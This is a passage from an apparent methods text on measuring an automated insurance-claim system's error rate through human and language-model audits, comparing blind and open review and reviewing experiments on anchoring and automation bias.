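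Adding auditors does not help with this if each reads different claims. Three auditors of the usual accuracy, each with a separate sample, would still report an average error rate of 3.56%. If all three read the same claims and the majority decided, most independent mistakes would be outvoted. The majority would catch about 90% of wrong approvals and pass 99.9% of right ones, giving an apparent error rate of 1.9%.

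Averaging several auditors' scores reduces only the error from slips. Suppose *k* auditors score the same claim, all share a mistake of size *b*, and also make independent slips with mean zero and variance σ². The expected squared error of their average score is *b*² + σ²/*k*. Adding auditors shrinks the second term but not the first. For example, if they all wrongly learned from the same manual that the invoice date counts, adding more auditors trained on that manual won't reduce *b*.

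Using several judges can sometimes correct for one person's habits. Bing's judges differed widely in severity, with 13 points between the first and third quartiles after Thomas and colleagues allowed for the number of pages already graded. A harsh judge would be just as harsh on a second reading, but in a panel of harsh and lenient judges the errors may roughly cancel out.

When most auditors get a kind of case wrong, voting makes things worse. If each is independently right with probability *p*, a majority of three is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is less than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. Epping and colleagues found that among the students who missed 51.1% of rare blasts, a majority of seven missed even more. The same could happen at the insurer, where the auditor described earlier catches 90% of duplicate payments but only 30% of wrong-year sessions. If seven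 such auditors made errors independently, their majority vote would catch 99.7% of the duplicates but only 13% of the wrong-year sessions.

Vague rules tend to produce disagreement between auditors, which makes the problem visible. Kalton and Stowel (1979), in *A Study of Coder Variability*, had six professional coders code the same survey answers and found them especially unreliable with general and "catch-all" codes. When everyone misreads a clear rule in the same way, their answers agree and the error can go unnoticed. *JABER* (2026) warns that people who share an interface and a task context can make correlated judgements, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

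### How accuracy changes with the work

Sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on the cases being audited as well as on the auditor. Suppose duplicate payments made up five-sixths of the software's errors, and the insurer fixes the fault that caused them. The true error rate falls from 2% to 0.33%. Only wrong-year sessions remain, so the auditor's sensitivity drops from 80% to 30%, although the auditor works as before. A sample of 2,000 now contains about seven wrong approvals. The auditor catches two of them and also flags 40 correct approvals. The apparent error rate falls only from 3.56% to 2.1%, even though the software makes a sixth as many errors.

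Even this assumes that the auditor's specificity stays at 98%. When errors are so rare, the auditor may demand more evidence before marking an approval wrong, or may start to flag trivial problems. If the insurer also cuts the audit team because the software has improved, the remaining auditors will have more files and less time for each. The insurer would have to measure its auditors' accuracy again, on the new claims and under the new workload, to learn whether it had risen or fallen.

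## Whether to hide the system's decision from the auditor

An auditor's accuracy also depends on what the audit form shows. A *blind audit* hides the system's decision from the auditor, while in an *open audit* the auditor sees it and accepts or rejects it. Survey statisticians call these independent and dependent verification, respectively. At the insurer, auditors would read the invoice, the policy and the patient's claims history in either kind of audit, but they would see the software's approval only in an open audit.

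The decision is only one of several things an insurer can hide.

| What the auditor might see | How the auditor might react |
|---|---|
| The decision ("approved") | Look for reasons to agree |
| The confidence score ("99% certain") | Skim the high-scoring claims |
| The explanation ("session 1 of 10") | Check the stated ground and nothing else |
| The fact that software decided | Trust or distrust the decision because of its source |
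| The reason for sampling ("patient complained") | Expect an error |
| Another auditor's verdict | Repeat it |

Hiding one item achieves little if another reveals it. An auditor who reads "session 1 of 10" knows that the software approved the claim, even if the decision doesn't appear on the form.

The FDA, the US drug regulator, distinguishes two levels of blinding in its guidance on trials of medical imaging agents, substances that make tissue visible on a scan. A fully blinded reader sees the scan and knows nothing else about the patient. A reader "blinded to outcome" may know the patient's history and test results, but not the final diagnosis. The FDA recommends that the trial protocol specify what readers will not know. An audit plan needs to do the same for auditors, because "blind" could refer to any combination of rows in the table.

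Even the name of a source can affect the judgement of a language model acting as an auditor. In an experiment in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), model judges compared two summaries from the same language model, but one was labelled as coming from a different kind of system. Although the labels gave no information about quality, with a plain prompt they shifted between 29% and 51% of the probability, depending on the judge, towards the answer that the label favoured.

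### The argument for a blind audit

The argument for blinding has three premises: an audit should provide evidence about the software that is independent of it, seeing the software's decision pulls the auditor's judgement towards that decision, and this pull is strongest where the software is plausibly wrong. If all three are true, an open audit tends to miss the errors that the insurer is looking for.

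Independence is desirable, but an audit can measure an error rate without it. If the insurer knew the sensitivity and specificity of auditors who see the software's decisions, it could allow for their mistakes, whatever the cause. But these two numbers would depend partly on the software. A new version with more convincing explanations might make as many errors as the old one but appear to make fewer, because auditors would reject fewer of its approvals. Blinding removes this problem, though it doesn't make the auditor fully independent. A blinded auditor who goes by the invoice date, as the software does, will still wrongly approve the December session.

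There is good evidence that people's judgements shift toward an answer they can see, although the size of the shift varies. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which crowdworkers who saw a language model's suggested labels often adopted them. Grading the model against the resulting labels raised its score on some categories by up to 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with labels from people who had seen no suggestions.

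Auditors may not be able to ignore a decision once they have seen it, even if they would rather not use it. Fath (2020), in *Exploring Preferences for 'Blinding' One's Own Judgment*, asked 203 people to rate a candidate for a job managing social media. The CV listed the same credentials each time but carried a photograph of either a younger or an older man. Everyone saw the photograph, including the 59% who had asked not to. Those people still rated the younger man about one point higher on a seven-point scale. The thin CVs may have made the older man less believable, but the gap was the same among people who had asked to see the photograph.

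There is less direct evidence that the pull is strongest when the software's error is plausible. Fath gives a reason to expect it, which is that people use what they already believe to interpret ambiguous evidence. A teacher who knows a student's multiple-choice score, for example, may read an unclear essay more or less generously because of it. The December session is similarly ambiguous, but a payment for trimming 13 toenails is not, and an auditor would probably reject it whether or not they could see the system's decision. Programmed checks already stop many such claims, so the errors that remain are likely to be plausible ones.

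The argument still works if the pull is equally strong on every claim. Suppose an open auditor simply accepts the software's decision on 30% of claims and judges the rest as a blind auditor would. In the sample of 2,000, this auditor catches 22 of the 40 wrong approvals, compared with the blind auditor's 32, and flags 27 right ones instead of 39. The apparent error rate is 2.5%, which is closer to the true 2% than the blind auditor's 3.56%, but more errors go unnoticed, as with the lenient auditor. If the software's true error rate rose to 15%, the apparent rate would be 13.7% in the blind audit and only 9.6% in the open audit.

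### The case for showing the decision

Blind review can take longer. Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, had two annotators check a language model's labels for the emotions that Polish texts might evoke. On 40 texts with the labels in view, the annotators agreed with the model, and with each other, 70% to 80% of the time. Without the labels, agreement was slightly lower and the work took about 50% longer, so the team kept showing the labels. The team measured only agreement, and on very few texts, so the small drop doesn't establish that the labels had little influence on accuracy.

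If blind review also took the insurer 50% longer, it could do 3,000 open reviews in the time needed for 2,000 blind ones. That would reduce the standard error from 0.31 to 0.26 percentage points, a small gain when the auditor's mistakes can shift the rate by more than a point. Open review may not save time either, since the crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* were no faster with suggestions than without.

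A better reason for an open audit is that the software may have found information the auditor lacks. Suppose a patient has bought cover for extra sessions, and this is recorded in a separate database. The software finds the record and rightly approves an eleventh session. A blind auditor without the record writes "deny" and raises a false alarm. The insurer can prevent this by adding the record to the file, without revealing the software's decision.

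Sometimes, though, the auditor has all the evidence and overlooks it. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a paper on inferring facts about people from what they write, annotators missed that the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggested the writer was vegetarian. A language model caught it. An auditor can check a suggestion like this only if the review isn't blind.

Blind auditors can also raise false alarms when a case has more than one acceptable answer. If the policy allows either €80 or €85 for a session, an auditor who writes €85 may flag a correct payment of €80. If differences like this lowered specificity from 98% to 96%, the audit would flag another 39 correct approvals, almost as many as there are wrong ones in the sample. A rule about which differences count as errors will prevent some of these false alarms, but nobody can list every acceptable answer in advance.

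And only an open audit can judge the software's reasons, or whether a decision was reasonable given what was known at the time.

### What an open audit can claim

*RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used an open audit to check labels produced by language models. The dataset contains records of AI agents training other models. Language models had picked out 90,738 decisions in these records, sorted them by type and judged their quality. Two people then reviewed a random sample of 400. They saw the original messages, the models' labels and the reasons for the quality judgements, and accepted or rejected each label. After a third reviewer settled the disagreements, the acceptance rates were 98.75% for identifying a decision properly, 99.5% for its type and 97.5% for its quality.

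The reviewers worked independently, but both had seen the models' answers. The published figures imply that both rejected the same ten quality judgements and split on only three, so they were evidently reading the material and applying similar standards. The audit supports the claim that people who see these labels and the evidence for them object to few of them, but it doesn't show how often the same people would have chosen those labels without seeing them first.

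The 2.5% rejection rate for quality is not an error rate either. If 4% of the labels were wrong, a reviewer as lenient as the insurer's second auditor, who catches half of the errors and wrongly flags one right answer in 200, would reject about 2.5% of all the labels. Zheng and colleagues also point out that the audit cannot estimate how many decisions the models overlooked, because the sample contained only decisions that the models had found.

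A blind check of the quality labels would have been fairly easy, since the reviewers could have rated each decision before seeing the models' rating. A blind check of the decision types would have been less useful, because two sensible people could often have chosen different types. There were 20 types plus "other", and a decision that combined several actions went under the most representative type. To check blindly which decisions the models had found, the reviewers would have had to read whole stretches of the records and mark the decisions themselves. That would have taken far longer, but it would also have revealed the decisions the models had missed.

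### When the auditor knows anyway

All 2,000 of the insurer's sampled claims were drawn from those the software approved. An auditor who knows this knows the decision on every claim, even if the word "approved" is deleted from the form. Nobody could tell from the results that the blinding had failed, because the auditor's answers would look the same if it had worked.

Adding claims that the software denied makes its decisions harder for the auditor to guess. With 500 denied claims among 2,500, an auditor who always guessed "approved" would still be right 80% of the time. With 2,000 of each, the guess would be right half the time, but the audit would be twice as large as one of approvals alone. A random sample of denied claims can also uncover wrongful denials. The insurer would have to exclude the denied claims when it calculates the error rate for approvals.

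Mixing also makes "deny" the right answer much more often. Given the prevalence effect, auditors may then write "deny" on less evidence. They would catch more wrong approvals but also raise more false alarms, so accuracy figures measured on approvals alone would not apply to the mixed pile.

The FDA similarly recommends combining medical scans from all the treatments in a trial into one set and giving them to readers in random order. It admits that a reader can sometimes tell from the image whether the patient had received the contrast agent, and that blinding may be infeasible if different treatments need different reading instructions.

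Insurance files contain their own clues to the system's decision. A payment date reveals an approval, as does a note that the patient rang to ask when the money would arrive. If only denied claims have a box for the ground of refusal, the form's layout alone reveals the decision. Log entries and status codes can also reveal it.

The insurer could test for leaks by asking auditors to guess the software's decision after they have recorded their own. A correct guess is weak evidence of a leak when the auditor and the software agree, because a good auditor expects good software to reach the same answer. But if auditors reviewing an evenly mixed sample often write "deny" and then correctly guess "approved", that suggests something in the file revealed the software's decision.

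### Whether evaluators choose to be blind

Blinding also fails if auditors look up the decision. Fath ran several experiments on whether people would avoid information that might bias them. In one, participants watched a video of someone doing a pattern-recognition task and estimated the share of correct answers. Of those who could choose whether to look at a profile of the performer first, 48% did. The profile mentioned a poor result on a maths test. Those who looked estimated 64% on average, while those who declined estimated 70%. The true figure was 69%.

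Many people choose to see information even when they think they shouldn't. In another experiment, participants graded a stranger's ideas for using a brick, believing their grades could earn the stranger a prize. Before grading, 46% chose to see the stranger's name and photograph, but only 18% of a separate group thought they should. Fath, Larrick and Soll (2022), in *Blinding curiosity*, found across seven studies that curiosity helps explain such choices. Fath, Zhang and Larrick (2025), in their review *Self-blinding and the benefits of willful ignorance*, add a second cause, mistaken beliefs about how useful the information is.

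The way an organisation offers the choice affects how often people choose to see information that could bias them. Fath, Larrick and Soll (2023), in *Encouraging self-blinding in hiring*, gave 798 people with hiring experience a checklist of facts about job applicants. Participants chose to see potentially biasing items, such as race or a photograph, 32% of the time when they had to opt out of seeing them and 22% when they had to opt in. They chose these items 33% of the time for themselves, but 21% when deciding what another recruiter should see. An insurer would therefore do better to hide the system's decision by default and let whoever designs the audit decide what auditors see.

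These experiments probably understate the temptation for an auditor. An applicant's photograph is almost useless for judging ability, whereas the software's decision is usually right. The insurer's software is right on 98% of its approvals, and the auditor's own verdicts on them are right 97.6% of the time. An auditor who wanted to be right as often as possible would therefore accept every approval, and the audit would find no errors.

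### Judging first and looking afterwards

People find it easier to wait for information than to give it up. In a hiring experiment with 1,199 participants, Fath found that 44% wanted to see the candidate's name and photograph before rating him when the only alternative was not to see them at all. When participants could also choose to see them after a first rating, only 21% wanted them beforehand. An audit can use the same order:

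1. The auditor judges the claim from the file and records the outcome it should have had.
2. The audit software locks this answer, so that nobody can change it.
3. The auditor sees the system's decision and its reasons.
4. The auditor keeps the first answer or enters a different one in a separate field, with a reason for the change.

The FDA describes a version of this for scans, called sequential unblinding. Readers record a fully blinded evaluation, which is locked before they receive any clinical information and read the scan again. The protocol states which evaluation will count as the main result. An insurer should also make that choice beforehand, or it could later publish whichever error rate looks better. *WhoSaidIt* likewise showed annotators the model's output only after their first judgement. If the auditor is a language model, the insurer can leave the decision out of the first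 prompt and save the answer before revealing the decision in a second.

Fath's hiring experiment gives some idea of how well this order works. Participants who saw the photograph first rated the younger candidate 0.80 points above the older one. Among those who saw it after a blind rating and could then revise, the gap was 0.39 points. The comparison is imperfect because participants chose whether to look, and more did so after rating (72%) than before (44%). The photograph could not have influenced the blind ratings, so the remaining gap probably came from the 19% or so who revised. This is a good reason to lock the auditor's first answer.

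The insurer should use the locked answers to calculate its error rate and to compare versions of the software. The later answers draw on all the evidence, so they are better for deciding what to do about each claim, such as whether to ask for the money back. If a claim goes to adjudication, the insurer has to decide separately which of these answers the adjudicator sees.

Suppose the insurer's blind auditor is then shown the software's decision on the 71 claims where the two disagree. The auditor withdraws 30 of the 39 false alarms, but also six of the 32 real errors. That leaves 35 flagged claims, an apparent error rate of 1.75%. The auditor now has the wrong answer on 23 claims instead of 47, but sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 65%. The eight wrong approvals that the auditor missed at first remain undetected, because the auditor has no reason to recheck claims on which the software agreed.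 The error rate based on the later answers will therefore usually be lower than the one based on the locked answers, whether or not it is closer to the truth.

The reasons for the changes help explain the difference. If auditors mostly cite a document that the blind file lacked, the insurer should add that document to the file for the next audit. If they mostly write that the software is probably right, they are deferring to the system they are supposed to check.

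## Experiments on people who are shown a machine's answer

An auditor who reads "approved" and then passes a wrong approval may have trusted the software too much, but might have done the same if a colleague had written the word or if it had no source. *Automation bias* means giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, so that its mistakes get through. Anchoring doesn't depend on who gave the answer. The difference matters to the insurer because warning auditors about the software's mistakes might reduce automation bias, but anchoring could continue as long as the form showed an answer.

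### How to tell the two apart

The insurer could separate the two by showing auditors the same decision under different names. It would collect claims that an expert panel considers wrongly approved, mix them with correct ones and divide its auditors at random into four groups. Suppose the groups differed only in a note on the claim, with these results:

| Note on the claim | Wrong approvals caught |
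|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| "Approved" | 65% |
| "Approved by a colleague" | 65% |
| "Approved by the software" | 60% |

In this invented example, seeing an answer lowers auditors' sensitivity by 15 points whoever gave it, and naming the software as its source lowers it by five more. Only those five points could be automation bias. If sensitivity had fallen below 80% only among auditors who saw the software named, the whole loss could be automation bias.

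A difference between the software and the colleague is not always a bias, though, because auditors who know that the software makes fewer mistakes have a good reason to give it more weight. The insurer would therefore have to tell the auditors that both are equally accurate. It should also ask the auditors who saw no source who or what they thought had approved the claim, because many would probably assume it was a computer.

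Researchers do not always distinguish anchoring from automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes anchoring on a machine's advice as one facet of automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors, counted every answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. A doctor could also give that answer because of anchoring, or by making the same mistake independently.

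### The same answer under different names

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues ran part of this comparison with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor diagnosed eight chest X-rays using written advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. Human experts prepared all the advice, but some doctors read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

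Wrong advice led to far more wrong diagnoses, whether or not it was labelled as coming from an AI. Among the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, as did 42% of the other doctors. The gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice was large on two X-rays with an abnormality in a place that doctors often overlook, which fits the idea that people defer most when a mistake is plausible. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when it carried the AI label, but the label did not significantly affect their diagnostic accuracy.

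This looks more like anchoring than automation bias, but the evidence is not conclusive. The label may have had a modest effect on accuracy (*p* = 0.18 for radiologists and 0.08 for the other doctors). Every doctor received advice, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have made the same mistakes without it.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* did include people who saw no machine suggestions. Crowdworkers assigned themes to 200 quotes from conversations about health and vaccination. Five people labelled each quote, and the majority decided. Without suggestions, the majority's labels overlapped with those of the language model GPT-4 by 40%. Other crowdworkers saw GPT-4's labels under the heading "Suggested tags" or "Suggested tags from AI", or found them already highlighted on the form. In those groups the overlap was between 81% and 87%, so naming the AI changed it by at most six points.

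The crowdworkers who were shown no source for the tags may still have guessed that they came from a machine, and no group saw tags attributed to a person. The task also had no agreed right answers, so the suggestions may have corrected some labels and spoiled others, but they did change the totals. The unaided majority applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to four quotes, while people who had seen suggestions applied it to 19. An insurer that counts errors by type could likewise see one type grow mainly because the software kept suggesting it.

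An experiment that compares only a machine's name with a person's can also mislead, because it doesn't show which name changed people's judgement. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people rated the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. On a five-point scale, the fallacious comments averaged 2.40 with no label, 2.53 when the label named an AI as the author and 3.35 when it named a human. The human label made readers more lenient. Without the unlabelled group, the gap between the other two could have been mistaken for suspicion of AI.

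Nahar and colleagues varied the supposed author of a text, whereas an auditor sees an earlier verdict on a claim. If the effect carried over to audits, the note "approved by a colleague" would do more harm than "approved by the software". *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports a hint of the same leniency. AI-written advice received higher marks for overall quality with a false, non-AI label than with no label, but most of the ratings did not depend on the label.

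### Rejecting correct answers

People can also reject a machine's correct answer because it came from a machine. Five radiology societies warn of this *algorithmic aversion* in their joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. The radiologists who gave AI-labelled advice poor ratings may have felt this aversion, though it did not noticeably affect their diagnoses. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, doctors received only correct advice and rated it higher when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human. They were most often right when AI-labelled advice came with marks on the X-ray.

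At the insurer, slight algorithm aversion could distort the error rate more than strong automation bias, because the auditor sees far more correct approvals than wrong ones.

### Checking a machine's figures

Most of these experiments asked people to diagnose, label or rate. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, set a task much closer to an audit. They recruited 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, one at a time, each with a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked the figure correct or incorrect. (The scope says whether emissions come from the company's own operations, from purchased electricity or from elsewhere in its supply chain.) The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they controlled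 what kind of mistakes appeared and where.

The experiment also varied three features of the task independently. The figures for the first three tables were either all correct or all wrong. Some participants had to type the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while others only had to mark it. Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus by finishing among the most accurate 10%. Only the remaining seven tables counted towards the results, and four of those came with a wrong figure.

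Participants were good at catching some errors and poor at catching others:

| Mistake in the figure | Participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Figure for another year or scope | about 77% |
| Figure that did not meet the definitions | 31% |

The definitions appeared in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen, but participants had to understand them to notice the third kind of mistake. The insurer's December session is similar. The invoice contains the right dates, and only the policy's rule about them shows that the approval was wrong.

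Another table suggests that the 31% probably arose because participants didn't understand the rules, rather than because they trusted the AI blindly. The figure for BlackBerry, the technology company, was correct, but recognising this required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Most people therefore accepted a wrong figure in one table and rejected a correct one in another. Because only three of the scored figures were correct, the BlackBerry table also accounts for about 26 percentage points of the overall rate at which participants rejected correct figures.

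#### Attitudes, pay and early errors

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants completed a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. These attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. People with a lower opinion of AI caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more of the right ones.

An insurer should not conclude from Beck and colleagues' experiment that it needs sceptical auditors, because four in seven of the figures participants saw were wrong. A participant who rejected everything would have scored 57%, against 43% for one who accepted everything. A sceptic whose sensitivity was five points higher than a colleague's and whose specificity was five points lower would do slightly better on those tables. On the insurer's 2,000 claims, the sceptic would catch two more wrong approvals but also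 flag 98 more right ones.

The bonus made no meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants were already doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed too hard to earn. The early errors had no clear effect either, although in previous studies people turned against algorithms after seeing them fail. Three tables may be too few to form or destroy trust. An auditor who has used the same software for years has much more evidence for judging it.

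#### The cost of having to correct

Beck and colleagues write in their abstract that requiring corrections "reduced human engagement and increased the tendency to accept incorrect suggestions". Participants who had to type the correct figure marked fewer figures as wrong than those who only had to mark the error. They missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and in the regression models the two groups were equally accurate.

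The results therefore support the narrower claim that extra work makes people less willing to object, whether or not the objection is justified. In the journal version, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) write more plainly that participants made fewer corrections and accepted incorrect suggestions more often, but the abstract still omits the fall in false alarms. The summary of the experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) omits it too.

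For the insurer, the false alarms matter at least as much. An auditor who must justify each flag in writing but can pass a claim with one click has a reason to demand more evidence of an error before flagging it. This would probably lower sensitivity and raise specificity, as with the lenient auditor. Beck and colleagues recommend that one group of people judge the answers and another correct those that the first group rejects. The insurer could instead require a short reason for every verdict, so that passing a claim takes as much work as flagging it.

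Beck and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in their experiment worked without suggestions. Some participants who missed an error might have made the same mistake if they had extracted the figure themselves. The experiment therefore cannot measure how seeing the AI's answer affected their judgement. It also cannot separate automation bias from anchoring, because every figure was labelled as the AI's.

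### Comparisons with unaided judgement

Rhue (2019), in *Beauty is in the AI of the Beholder*, compared people who saw a machine's answer with people who did not. Crowdworkers rated photographs of 26 Miss America contestants for beauty or guessed the contestants' ages. Some first saw the score from Face++, a commercial face-analysis program. Rhue expected beauty, which has no right answer, to be more open to influence than age, and reported that seeing the program's score moved people's answers towards it only for beauty.

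| Average gap between participant and program | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty (out of 100) | 13.8 | 10.0 |
| Age (years) | 6.3 | 3.9 |

The gap also shrank for age, by 2.4 years, or more than a third. Rhue's regression did not detect this, apparently because it used the signed difference for age, in which guesses above the program's cancel out those below it. The beauty regression used the size of the gap. If the ratings were independent, the fall in the age gap is about four times its standard error, so the figures suggest that the program's answers pulled people's ratings toward them for both age and beauty.

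Seeing a guess from the program Face++ did not help people estimate age. They were off by an average of 8.0 years without it and 9.0 years with it, though a difference of that size could be chance. Face++ was off by 9.6 years. An insurer therefore cannot assume that its auditors won't be swayed by a machine's error just because a claim has one right answer.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found much larger effects among specialists. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

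| Radiologist's experience | Correct grades with a right suggestion | Correct grades with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If correct suggestions helped, these differences are larger than the harm done by wrong ones. Suppose the least experienced radiologists would have graded 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own. Correct suggestions would then have raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points, and wrong ones would have lowered it by 40. Working out how much each effect actually contributed to the 60-point gap would require unaided grades for the same mammograms.

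*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a later experiment that did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI markings and once without. Of the scans on which the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable without the markings but only 23.3% with them. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced ones.

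Experience protected these readers better than it had protected the radiologists grading mammograms, but the study had only three readers at each level of experience. The task may also have made the AI's mistakes easier to catch. The AI marked a specific spot on the scan, and an expert could look there and see that it was a harmless variation. When software wrongly approves a claim, the form doesn't show the auditor which rule the software misapplied.

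### How much weight people give the advice

Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied whether the person or the machine should go first in radiology. Rosbach and colleagues cite this study among those in which cognitive limits kept people from benefiting fully from a machine's help. In their own experiment, the person always went first. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. This resembles an audit in which the auditor locks an answer before seeing the system's, but with a long break between the steps.

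When answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If an auditor values a treatment at €80, sees that the software paid €100 and settles on €90, the weight is 0.5. A weight of zero means the auditor ignored the software, and a weight of one means the auditor adopted its figure. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and another study in which family doctors moved 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate of cancer risk.

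Moving towards advice is often sensible. If the advice is as good as the person's own estimate and independent of it, the best final answer is halfway between the two. In Rosbach and colleagues' statistical model, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and more under time pressure. They interpret this as confirming anchoring bias. But the AI also improved the experts' performance overall, so its almost equal influence does not by itself show that they relied on it too much.

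A correct answer that becomes wrong after the expert sees faulty advice is a better sign of trouble. This happened at a rate of about 7%, within the 6% to 11% range that an earlier review found in other medical fields. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but not more frequent.

Some of these changes might have occurred without any advice, just as the Swedish coders sometimes contradicted their own earlier codes. Everyone worked with the AI in the second round, so there was no comparison group of experts who made both estimates unaided. Such a group would have shown how many correct answers become wrong through inconsistency alone, and how much of any improvement came from practice rather than from the AI.

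### Language models as auditors

Language models also tend to anchor on numbers. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reviews experiments in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave different estimates depending on whether they had first seen a high or a low number. The size of the shift varied by model, and instructions meant to prevent it had limited success. These models are several generations old, and estimating a quantity is a different task from judging a claim.

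Nahar and colleagues gave their labelled comments to three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Unlike people, the models did not become noticeably more lenient towards fallacies when the label named a human author. Ratings differed much more between models than between labels. Gemini rated sound comments 1.24 points higher than fallacious ones, while the gap was 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for Claude. Among people who saw no label, the gap was about 1.4.

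In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, model judges had to choose between two summaries, and labels had a large effect on them. The results of the two experiments might differ because a judge who finds two summaries almost equally good may use any available clue to decide between them. Neither experiment used labels that gave someone else's conclusion about the item, so a model that ignores an author's name might still defer to the word "approved".

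The insurer can test this on its own claims more cheaply than it can test people. It would run the model on each claim in separate sessions, with no decision shown, with "approved" and with "denied". It would then repeat the last two with the decision attributed to the software or to a colleague. If the model keeps no memory between sessions, the same claim can serve in every condition. The insurer should also run each version several times, since the model's verdict may vary even when the prompt stays the same.

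### From experiments to audits

People in these experiments met wrong answers far more often than the insurer's auditors would.

| Experiment | Participants' task | Machine answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | Diagnose | 2 of 8 |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Grade mammograms | 12 of 40 |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* | Look for aneurysms | 10 of 20 |
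| Beck and colleagues | Check figures | 4 of 7 |
| The insurer's audit | Check approvals | 1 in 50 |

The machine's answer could influence people more in an audit. Someone who sees the software fail on a quarter of cases can become wary, whereas an auditor may read dozens of correct approvals between two wrong ones. The prevalence effect would also make the auditor slower to report an error. On the other hand, doctors have good reason to use an AI's help in reaching the right diagnosis, while an auditor's job is to look for the software's mistakes. That might make auditors more critical, though Beck and colleagues' participants had much the same job and still missed most of the errors that they needed to understand the rules to notice.

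Given these experiments, showing auditors the software's decision would probably change their verdicts, even if the form didn't mention that software had made it. But the experiments don't provide a number the insurer could use to adjust its error rate. To get one, the insurer would have to run the comparison with its own auditors, which is expensive because errors are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60%, each group of auditors would need to judge about 80 wrong approvals. At an error rate of 2%, that takes a random sample of about 4,000 claims, all with reference labels. Four groups would need about 16,000 readings in total.

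The insurer could add known wrong approvals to a smaller pile until they made up, say, a third of it. Each group would then have to read only about 240 claims. But the auditors would soon notice how often the software was wrong, and might trust it less than they do in their ordinary work.

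## Blind and open second checks compared in practice

The experiment the insurer would need is expensive, but a few organisations have done something close to it in their ordinary work. Statistics Sweden measured how many mistakes an open check left in its census codes. In breast-screening programmes in the Netherlands and England, some second readers have worked blind and others have been able to see the first reader's decision.

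People made nearly all of the first decisions in this work, which limits what the insurer can learn from it. A clerk's mistakes include many random slips, whereas software tends to make the same mistake on every similar claim. A checker may also hesitate to contradict a colleague but not a program. An effect found among colleagues could therefore be larger or smaller when software makes the first decision.

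### An open check on census codes

Lyberg recalls that Statistics Sweden more or less took open checks for granted when it planned its 1965 census. In these checks, a second clerk saw the code that the first had assigned and either kept or changed it. Statistics Sweden then received evaluation results from the US Bureau of the Census, and in 1967 it tested how well its own checks had worked.

The reference labels were the majority codes of the three skilled coders, who had recoded a sample of the checked forms. The office compared these labels with the first clerks' codes and with the codes that stood after the open check. In one of the four subsamples, the results for an easy question and a hard one were:

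| | Relationship to head of household | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cases compared | 1,147 | 548 |
| Wrong before the open check | 19 | 80 |
| Wrong after the open check | 9 | 53 |
| Mistakes removed | 53% | 34% |

These are net figures, since a checker could also replace a right code with a wrong one. Nearly 10% of the industry codes were still wrong after the check. Checking the census codes cost more than a fifth as much as the coding itself. Lyberg argues that this was not a waste, because simply having a check has a good effect on everyone involved in the coding.

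The gap between 53% and 34% is uncertain. The first clerks made only 19 mistakes on the easy question, so the gap is about one and a half standard errors.

Lyberg also warns that the majority standard probably makes the open check look worse than it was, because a clerk's code that the checker left alone counts as a missed mistake even when an outvoted skilled coder chose the same code. If 20 of the 80 industry mistakes were of this kind and the checkers left all 20 alone, the check would have removed 27 of the remaining 60 mistakes, or 45%.

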